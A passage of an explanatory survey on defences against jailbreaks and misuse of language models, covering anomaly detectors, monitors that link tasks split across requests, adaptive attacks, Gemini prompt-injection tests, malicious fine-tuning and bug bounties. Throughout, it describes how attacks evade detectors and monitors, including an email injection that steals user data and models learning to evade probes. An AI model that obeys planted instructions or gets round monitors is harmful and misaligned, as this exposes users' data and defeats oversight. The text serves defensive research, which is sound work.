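At every layer, MTK ranks the prompts in the bank by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. If the 40 closest prompts are all malicious and the next is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 41. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, which gives one number per layer.

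Harmless prompts tend to keep low ranks throughout. Jailbreaks are often among the malicious prompts in the middle layers and move closer to the harmless ones later. An *isolation forest* learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts alone. It splits the data at random many times and scores a prompt as more unusual when it takes fewer splits to separate it from the rest.

The researchers compared MTK with four earlier detectors that read a model's internal signals. They attacked each one with a version of GCG adapted to it, with full access to the model and the detector. They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of innocent requests that look harmful. The adapted attacks in this table targeted Llama-2-7B:

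| Detector | Ordinary GCG detected | Adapted GCG detected | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 5% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 4% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 5% | 32% |

On a second model, Vicuna-7B, MTK detected 85% of the adapted attacks and the other four methods detected none. SelfDefend, which uses a language model to judge the prompt, detected 99% of ordinary GCG attacks but wrongly flagged 55% of the harmless prompts that looked harmful.

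A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the innocent test prompts, which helped it avoid false alarms. When the researchers trained the other detectors on similar prompts, false alarms fell, but in most cases so did detection rates. SaP's false alarm rate dropped from 3% to 1%, while its detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%. The extra data therefore doesn't explain all of MTK's advantage, but MTK's false alarm rate of 2% may be too optimistic for other kinds of innocent prompts.

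The result against adaptive attacks is also tentative. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to the prompt would alter them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore used three approximate objectives, and a better approximation might make the attack stronger. Using ranks might stop standard attacks only by misdirecting them, as most of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had done.

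They report that 17% of adapted attacks on Llama-2-7B both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. They calculated this by multiplying the 72% that drew a harmful answer by the 24% that MTK missed, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. The figure would be 24% if every missed attack had also drawn a harmful answer, as happened in the RTV experiments.

### Tasks split across requests

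A detector that examines one prompt at a time can't detect a harmful task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, which is visible in a single message, from harm that a monitor can recognise only in context. The distinction isn't always sharp because, according to the paper, an agent working through a split task often takes harmful intermediate steps, such as obtaining someone's credentials, well before the task is complete.

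Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts is easy to automate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful agent tasks, each of which a language model divided into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers ran each one separately through three guard models.

The obvious defence is to remember what each user has already asked. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests this kind of defence, which needs a stable identifier such as an account. An attacker can switch accounts, but this takes effort and may require new payment details or identity checks. Creating many accounts can itself look unusual.

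### Memory across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that keeps a memory across all accounts. To test it, they first built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided difficult cybersecurity exercises among separate GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw the whole task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37–40% with these agents. A standard monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

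The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a score for suspiciousness.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system assigns the conversation to the cluster of earlier conversations with the most similar meaning, or starts a new cluster.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they form an attack.

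The researchers hid these attacks in harmless traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

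Memory helped in both cases, and because the final review is rare, about 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor. But a refusal rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations were refused for every 272 harmful ones in the larger test. Attacks are probably much rarer than 1 in 100 on a real service, and the researchers found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

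Memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. In two months of testing by six attackers with full access to the monitor, Brown and colleagues found that the attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions, so the monitor had several related examples to compare.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026) tested memory against attackers who refine a prompt over thousands of attempts. The experiments used a version of the same cluster monitor and two automated attacks whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each request. Adding memory reduced the success rate of PAIR from 80% to 9% and that of the other attack from 77% to 0%, but attacks adapted to the memory succeeded in up to 100% of cases. Even with no attack under way, the memory raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%,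 because blocking a cluster also blocks every later request that resembles it.

### Training a detector to connect the parts

Clustering by meaning works poorly when the parts of a task have little in common. A question about wiring and a question about fertiliser are far apart in meaning, even if both serve the same attack. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to place such parts close together, without using any account data.

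They collected 8,681 malicious tasks and had three language models split them. They also split 250,625 harmless tasks with the same models, so that the detector couldn't rely on the style of the splitting. The detector turns each request i into a list of numbers zᵢ. For a request from a malicious task, the training loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

The outer sum runs over P, the other requests in the batch that belong to the same malicious task as request i, and the inner sum runs over every request in the batch except i (j ≠ i). The product zᵢ·zₚ measures similarity, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

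For example, suppose that τ = 0.1 and a request has a similarity of 0.2 to its only partner and 0.6 to one harmless request. The fraction inside the brackets is 0.018 and the loss is 4.0. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.001. Training pushes other requests away from harmless ones but never pulls harmless requests together, because that would pack ordinary topics into tight clusters that look like attacks.

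TwinGate blocks a request if it lies close enough to any earlier request in this trained space. A second, unmodified model first checks for near-duplicates and repeats the earlier decision for them, so that popular harmless questions don't trigger alarms. The first part of an attack always passes. In one test, TwinGate let through an average of 1.65 requests before the first block.

TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77% of malicious tasks not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every request raised the success rate to 16%, and an attack with full access to the detector's weights raised it to 18%.

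TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four data-centre processors, and 99% of them took under 0.3 seconds. One processor can store about six million past requests, but at full speed that many arrive in about an hour. Merging similar entries lets the memory cover a longer period, and TwinGate worked nearly as well with one entry for every four requests. Even then, the memory covers only hours of requests on a busy service.

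### Harmful requests that look ordinary

Four months later, TwinGate's lead researcher published a much less favourable test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It used 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 pieces of functionality, and 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same pieces from simulated users who never combined them into an attack. To count as useful, a defence could block at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

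None of the ten policies they tested could stop the attacks within those limits. Within both limits, TwinGate and a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked essentially nothing. The best realistic method, which summarises earlier requests and judges them together with the new one, let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A defence with privileged information about exactly what each request provided could stop every attack, but only by blocking about 22% of the matched harmless requests.

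Five of eight scoring methods ranked a request for one of the relevant pieces above an unrelated request 97–99% of the time, so the detectors didn't fail because they misunderstood the requests. But once the researchers removed a stock phrase that marked the harmless examples, the methods could barely tell attackers' requests from harmless requests for the same thing. The difference lay in what the user later did with the answers, which the service couldn't see. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on any defence that can't see this.

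TwinGate's better results came from a test in which harmless users mostly asked about different things from the attackers. It was also trained on a different mix of tasks, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar material. We also don't know how often honest users of a real service ask for the same pieces as an attacker. If they rarely do, the matched test underestimates how well TwinGate would work in practice.

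### What the methods train

Most of these methods leave every language model unchanged:

| Method | What the developer fits | Examples of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | A threshold | None |
| JBShield | Two directions and their thresholds | About 30 per attack type |
| RTV | Averages, covariances and a threshold | No jailbreaks, but plain harmful prompts |
| MTK | An isolation forest and a threshold | No jailbreaks, but plain harmful prompts |
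| Monitors that cluster requests | Thresholds for clustering and review | Some, to tune the thresholds |
| TwinGate | A fine-tuned language model and two thresholds | Thousands of split malicious tasks |

Only TwinGate involves fine-tuning, and it is the furthest from pure anomaly detection because it learns from labelled malicious tasks. The methods that calibrate on a few hundred prompts are easier to update, but what counts as normal depends heavily on the prompts the developer chose. A service whose users write mostly in Bengali or mostly in code would need its own calibration.

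### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to anomaly detection is that it often flags harmless behaviour and can miss harmful behaviour that looks normal. Both problems appear in these experiments. A threshold set to flag the oddest 5% of harmless prompts will produce false alarms at that rate even if nobody attacks. PAIR's fluent prompts and the split programming tasks caused harm while looking much like ordinary use.

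Supporters reply that an anomaly score doesn't have to decide anything by itself. It can choose which conversations get a closer look, as the clusters do in Brown and colleagues' monitor. Consider the earlier invented service, with 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them malicious. Its detector, run on everything, raises 950 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Suppose an anomaly score first selects 5% of the harmless conversations and 80% of the malicious ones:

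- The detector now reads about 500,000 conversations instead of 10 million.
- It raises 760 true alarms, so the service misses 190 more malicious conversations than before.
- If the two systems make independent errors, false alarms fall to about 250, and 75% of alarms are right instead of 16%.
- If the same odd but harmless conversations confuse both systems, all 5,000 false alarms could remain, and only 13% of alarms would be right.

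The benefit therefore depends on whether the second check uses different evidence from the first. A developer can avoid the extra misses by running the content detector on everything and using the anomaly score only to select additional cases for review. The content detector then still checks attacks that look ordinary.

Even this arrangement would miss a split task whose parts look harmless both alone and together. For such cases, Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from outside the conversation, such as verified identities or payment records, and limiting retries or what users can do with the model's output. Account patterns have helped developers find real campaigns, but stricter identity checks reduce privacy and make the service harder for honest people to use.

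## Tests with automated attackers that adapt to the defence

JBShield and the cluster monitors stopped most attacks until researchers built attacks specifically for them. The same thing had happened several times in image recognition, where researchers came to treat any result against fixed attacks as provisional.

### How adaptive testing became the standard

In 2017 almost no published defence for image classifiers had been tested against an attack designed for it. In 2018 about a third had been, and by 2020 nearly all new ones had. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether the better tests had led to better defences. They selected 13 defences from leading conferences, aiming to cover different ideas, and broke all of them. Most added no robustness, since the attacks reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of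 an undefended one.

The developers of almost all 13 defences had run adaptive tests. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a poor objective. An automated attack searches for the input that maximises some score, and in several of these tests a high score didn't mean that the attack had worked, so even a perfect search could have failed.

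Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. But no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, so they concluded that adaptive testing can't be fully automated. A person has to study the defence and decide what the software should search for.

Adversarial training held up better than most approaches. It trains the classifier on attacks against itself, by choosing weights θ that minimise

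average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is a change too small for a person to notice. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current classifier's error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Athalye and colleagues failed to lower the published accuracy figures, but those figures were modest. The best-known version classified 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, while an ordinary classifier gets about 95% right when not under attack.

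Adversarial training also depends on the attack used during training. If that attack rarely finds real weaknesses, the classifier learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with the developers' own ideas were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### What a fair test specifies

The failures in image recognition suggest four rules for testing any defence:

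- The attacker knows the defence in its final form.
- The report states what the attacker can see, such as replies only, output probabilities or the full weights.
- The report states the attacker's budget in queries, search steps or money.
- The headline figure is the success rate of the best attack, since a real attacker would not use the average one.

Even a test that follows all four rules can only give a lower limit on the danger:

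best success among attacks tried ≤ best success among attacks allowed

A low success rate can therefore mean a strong defence or a weak test. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a weak test. One is that an attacker with less access to the model succeeds more often than one with more access, who could have used the same attack. Another is that letting the attacker make much larger changes to the picture doesn't raise the success rate.

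The rules are harder to apply to text. In tests of image classifiers, the attacker can change an image only by a set amount, but an attacker can send a language model almost anything. The attacker's budget is often the only limit, so a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

Many language-model defences have failed under such tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues fully or substantially broke 12 published defences, several of which relied on training.

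### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test by a developer. It covers prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, the user might ask Gemini to summarise recent emails, one of which contains planted instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker. This differs from a user asking for harmful help, but the defence is similar in that the model is trained to recognise a malicious instruction and not act on it.

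The attacker writes one text and doesn't know what private information the conversation will contain. An attempt counts as a success only if Gemini makes a correctly formed request to a tool, such as its email function, with the right information in it. The attack's score is then

success rate = successful conversations / all test conversations

The attack methods refined their texts on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers scored the resulting texts on 500 others. Some attackers had access only to Gemini's output, while others also had its output probabilities.

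In every setting, at least one of three attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce. These figures describe the model alone, whereas customers use a version with further safeguards.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences that left Gemini's weights unchanged. Four added or altered text in the prompt, and four tried to detect attacks. With a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless material, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though it had not been designed to evade the filter.

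Shi and colleagues ran each of the three attack methods against each defence twice, once with texts prepared for the undefended model and once with texts refined against the defence. The refined texts did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons but worse in the other eight, even though the attack had more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models gave the search confusing feedback while remaining just as vulnerable, as many image defences had. Testers should therefore run both versions and report the result of whichever does better.

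#### What adversarial fine-tuning gained

For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools and has access to private information.
2. They ran their automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, and inserted these into the conversations.
3. They generated safe replies by adding a protective warning to the prompt, and kept those in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

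Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the safe replies without the warning, and Google also applied reinforcement learning. The email tool appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool did not. The researchers then attacked Gemini 2.5 afresh, with passport numbers as the target:

| Tool | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
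| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues describe this drop of 47 percentage points as a reduction of about 47%. But an attacker can choose the most effective method. The best attack on the email tool became about half as successful, while the best attack on the calendar tool still worked nearly every time.

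The largest gains were against Beam Search, which produces random-looking text. TAP and Actor Critic produce ordinary language, and their instructions were harder for the model to distinguish from legitimate ones. Anomaly detectors also have more difficulty with attacks written in ordinary language.

A static test made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the training data and contained injections prepared against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there.

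Even the adaptive results don't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability partly offset the gains, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. But the same attack methods produced both the training data and the test attacks, which favours the defence. An unfamiliar method might succeed more often than any in the table.

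The training apparently did little harm to general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer, which put it level with other leading models at the time. This shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but it doesn't show what the same model would have scored without the training.

A simpler defence worked better in this test. Following the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it suits their test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and that it may do worse against longer attacks.

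### SelfDefend and the limits of a developer's own test

SelfDefend produced many false alarms in the MTK experiments but looks much stronger in its developers' tests (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *SELFDEFEND*). The system runs a detector in parallel with the answering model, which adds almost no delay for ordinary users, and releases the answer only if the detector finds no harm.

The researchers made their detectors by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's judgements of prompts from an Anthropic collection of 38,961 conversations. One version, "direct", picks out the harmful part of a prompt, while the other, "intent", first summarises what the user is really asking for and then gives a verdict.

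With white-box access to the detector alone, GCG got past the direct version 8% of the time, the intent version 9% of the time and the original Llama Guard 100% of the time. All three detectors started from Llama-2-7B, so the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained and prompted them. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute it to the fact that their detectors identify the harmful content before judging it, whereas Llama Guard gives its verdict first. They didn't test this explanation separately.

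Across all their adaptive tests, success rates ranged from 0% to 32%:

| Attack | What it had to defeat | Direct version | Intent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, white-box | Detector alone | 8% | 9% |
| RLbreaker, black-box | Detector alone | 0% | 0% |
| HouYi, black-box | Detector alone | 21% | 17% |
| PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, black-box | Detector and answering model | 0–27% | 1–25% |
| GCG, white-box | Detector and answering model | 32% | 4% |

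The ranges cover four answering models. The white-box attack on both parts used only Llama-2-7B-chat.

The 8% and 9% success rates against the detectors alone are probably well below the true worst case. Any prompt that gets past both the detector and the answering model has also got past the detector, so attacking the detector alone should be easier. Yet GCG succeeded 32% of the time against both parts of the direct system and 8% against its detector alone. For the intent version, black-box attacks on the whole system succeeded up to 25% of the time, while the white-box attack on the detector reached only 9%. Athalye and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of a weak search.

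SelfDefend has an advantage over Llama Guard against that attack, but the advantage is smaller over newer detectors. In the black-box tests of the whole system, attack success rates with Llama Guard 3 were often within a few percentage points of those with SelfDefend. When the answering model was GPT-4, for example, PAIR succeeded 23% of the time with Llama Guard 3, and 20% and 24% of the time with the two SelfDefend detectors. The white-box comparison did not include Llama Guard 3.

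Developers' own tests can overstate how well a defence works, even when the developers are honest. Developers can publish a good result once their attacks fail, so they have less reason to keep looking for a successful attack than outsiders, who have nothing to publish until they find one. Developers also tend to run existing attacks with a fixed budget, because designing a new attack is a research project. Tests are more convincing when they include a result unfavourable to the developer, such as Google's 94.6%.

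### Model size and computing power

Google's experience suggests that larger and more capable models do not automatically become harder to attack. Shi and colleagues have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and robustness to injections did not improve along with general ability. Better instruction-following sometimes made a model easier to attack. The researchers also mention early evidence that capability helps when developers combine it with deliberate reasoning about the attack, so size may matter more for models trained to reason about safety.

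Adversarial training should make use of extra computing power, but it also needs a lot of it. In the image version, each training step includes a search for the most damaging change to the image. If that search takes k steps, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training needs roughly k + 1 times as much computation overall. With a ten-step search, it needs about 11 times as much.

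Attacks on language models need longer searches. TAP took 2,160 queries to find its best text against Gemini 2.5, so running a new search at every training step would be impractical. Google instead prepared its supervised training data in advance, so much of the training covered attacks that had already worked rather than those that would work best against the model as it changed. This may partly explain why new attacks still succeeded.

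The Gemini results give some idea of how many queries an attacker needs. Against Gemini 2.0, TAP needed 2,700 queries on the email tool and 4,320 on the calendar tool to find its best text. The search took no more queries against the newer model. The text it found for the email tool was much less effective than before, but for the calendar tool the attacker got nearly the same success with half the queries. These counts show when each search reached its own best result, not how many queries it takes to reach a given success rate.

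Google's tests changed the model, the training and the attack texts all at once, so they can't show whether attack or defence gains more from the same amount of computation. A proper comparison would increase both sides' computation together and measure which side gained. The two sides also benefit differently from computation they do once, since a single round of adversarial training protects every user, while an attacker who finds a successful text can reuse it on many victims.

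### Attackers who can retrain the model

An attacker who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals through further training, without having to find a prompt that the model fails to recognise as abuse. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, where the customer supplies training data but never receives the weights.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Most of the attacks involved fine-tuning, and two of the fine-tuning attacks used only harmless data, to represent developers who weaken a model by accident. For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are compliant, specific and convincing.

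A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by no more than a tenth. Tampering can damage a model so much that it may be of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to everything. When the researchers removed the condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

Even with the condition, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks, and these also failed. One of them, called TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

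Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, the tuned defences still left scores of at least 0.82.

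Test results need to include the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences against malicious training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. A defence that holds for a few hundred steps may prevent accidental damage or stop a careless amateur, but it does little to stop anyone prepared to train a bit longer.

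In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to tamper with. After the same kind of malicious fine-tuning on 64 examples, Llama 3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion. Qwen3 scored 0.86 with 32 billion and 0.81 with 8 billion. The gap may come partly from better answers rather than fewer refusals, since specific and convincing text scores higher. This is still a concern, because a more capable model can give more useful help once it stops refusing.

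In these experiments, Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that teach a model to refuse. Some developers instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals learns less.

### Safety that harmless training removed

A model's resistance to one kind of tampering may say little about another. *ALIGNMENT VIA TRAINING AGAINST PROBES WITHOUT LOSING MONITORABILITY* (2026) trains models using probes that detect harmfulness in their activations. If z(h) is the probe's raw score at one token, with positive values indicating harm, training reduces

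loss = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL

The first term is zero once every score is at or below −1. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets how strongly training penalises this change.

When the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to evade it, so training was in effect an adaptive attack on the probe. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40, because all the activations had shifted to the probe's safe side while harmful and harmless text remained distinguishable. Updating the probe after every step of model training prevented this evasion, and harmfulness fell sharply.

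The method seemed durable at first. The researchers had started from a version of Llama 3 8B without refusals, and the retrained models rarely refused explicitly, tending instead to reinterpret a harmful request as an innocent one or to produce garbled text. An attack that removes a model's refusal direction therefore had little to remove. It raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with continuously updated probes by no more than 0.07.

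Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect. After training on 400 harmless conversations, one probe-trained model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. When a fifth or more of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the standard one, scored at least 0.66.

The researchers suggest that further training may have overridden their safety training, which was a small adjustment to a model whose refusals had already been removed, but they did not test this. If they are right, the collapse was due more to the starting model than to the probes. They also did not adapt their jailbreak tests to the probe method, so we don't know how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

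Standard Llama's good result on harmless data also depends on the conditions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning raised the same model's average harmfulness to 0.35. They used different data and searched for the most damaging settings, whereas the probe researchers used fixed settings.

### Fine-tuning on security material

Some developers have good reasons to train on alarming content. For example, a company may train an assistant for its security staff on descriptions of real attacks. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, measured how such training affects four open models. Their 54,928 training examples describe malware, phishing and other attacks but contain no working malicious code.

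On tests of prompt injection, Mistral 7B's failure rate rose from 9.1% to 68.7%. The other three models started between 7.8% and 9.5% and ended between 63.2% and 72.0%. Failure rates also rose by about 40 percentage points or more in the six other categories, which included misinformation and disclosure of sensitive information.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the training examples to include warnings, legal limits and an explanation of the defensive use. After training on this version, Mistral 7B failed 6.3% of the injection tests, fewer than before any fine-tuning. On the misinformation tests it failed 20.8% of the time, which was far below the 74.6% after training on the first version but still above the original 16.0%.

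The improvement shows that the way training examples present dangerous material can matter a great deal. But the tests were a fixed collection from garak, an open-source testing program, and nobody adapted them to the retrained models. ElZemity and colleagues also measured only failures and running time, so a model could have scored better by becoming less willing to help with security work. Rewriting the data is also a precaution only for honest developers, because someone who wants a harmful model would train on the original version.

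### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

A company that fine-tunes closed models for customers can inspect each job before releasing the model. Checking the training examples one by one isn't enough, because attackers can build a harmful dataset from examples that each look harmless. The finished model may also pass ordinary safety tests and misbehave only when the attacker prompts it in a particular way.

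Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to inspect fine-tuning jobs. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a set of 330 harmful requests, adjusting them to fit any pattern it has noticed in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers gave instructions but did not train for the task.

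"Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents" tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent audited eight malicious jobs based on published attacks and five harmless jobs, 20 times each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best combination of tools detected the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs. Running the harmful requests on the fine-tuned model without adjusting them detected 19.4%, and reading the training data alone detected 23.1%.

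Giving the agent more tools did not always help. With no false alarms allowed, the combination that had reached 56.2% detected only 6.2%, while a simpler one detected 45.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning can damage safety by accident, so extra investigation sometimes found real weaknesses in harmless jobs, and the agent gave those jobs high scores too.

The false-positive rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. With so few harmless models, the rate on a real service could be quite different. Even if it stayed at 1%, about 95% of flagged jobs would be harmless if 1 job in 1,000 were malicious. That may be acceptable when a person reviews the flags, since companies handle far fewer fine-tuning jobs than conversations.

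The 56.2% figure was also measured on attacks that predate the agent. Egler and colleagues discuss attackers who might add training documents only to distract the auditor. An attacker who can submit many jobs and see which ones pass would have the same advantage as one who can see when a detector blocks a prompt.

### Marking phishing text from open models

Nobody can audit what happens to an open model after someone downloads it. In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues accept that criminals will obtain and retrain such models, and try to make the models' output easier to recognise. Before release, the developer fine-tunes the model to include hidden tags whenever it writes phishing emails, fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious links. Software can then look for the tags in incoming mail.

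The training minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss on examples of tagged phishing text, subject to three limits:

- The loss on ordinary text may rise only slightly.
- The weights may move only a short distance from the original ones.
- The model's predictions must stay close to those of the original.

The limits are meant to preserve the model's usefulness and hide the change, so that someone who retrains the model has no reason to look for it. The researchers use them to guide the design but don't set exact values. Pang and colleagues tested several ways of inserting the tags in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and their tests included jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning. The abstract reports detection accuracy above 90% in all four settings, although the introduction gives 85% for the less visible kind of tag. Checking for tags took about 1% as long as comparable detection methods.

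Pang and colleagues argue that publicly known defences fail because attackers know what to remove, so their own defence depends on keeping its tags secret. This conflicts with the rule that a test should assume the attacker knows the defence. A defence can legitimately rely on a secret that is easy to change, such as a password, but the developer of an open model can't change the tags in copies that people have already downloaded. Every organisation that checks email for the tags must also know them, and each additional one makes a leak more likely.

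A criminal who knows that some models carry tags could also choose an untagged one, such as any model released before the scheme began. Paladin would therefore work best against people who use whatever model is convenient, and its value would depend on how many developers adopted it.

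## Tests with human attackers paid to break the defence

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to study a defence before software can search for its weaknesses. Bug bounties, which software companies have long used to find security flaws, pay outsiders to study defences in this way. Anthropic has run several for its Constitutional Classifiers, the detectors it trains from written rules.

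### How the bounties work

In the current design, participants get access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't check the answers.

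They illustrate this with a model of a project with many steps. In a simplified version, an attacker needs ten pieces of advice and has a 60% chance of getting each in full, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because attackers can retry and a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones.

Language models grade the answers. A model without safeguards first answers each question, and a second model lists the details that recur in its answers. A grader then gives the attacker's answer a point for each of these details it contains. An answer passes if it earns at least half the average score of the model without safeguards, so if that average is 8 points, 4 is enough. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it passes on at least six of the eight questions.

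### The first programme

Sharma and colleagues' first programme used ten questions and paid up to $15,000 per report. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. By that stricter standard, the most successful participant reached six across all of their reports combined. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so the choice of questions can make the same defence look strong or weak.

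Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some drew out very long answers that collected points through volume, and others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the detector had raised a flag. Tests need to cover both the detector and the surrounding software, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in either.

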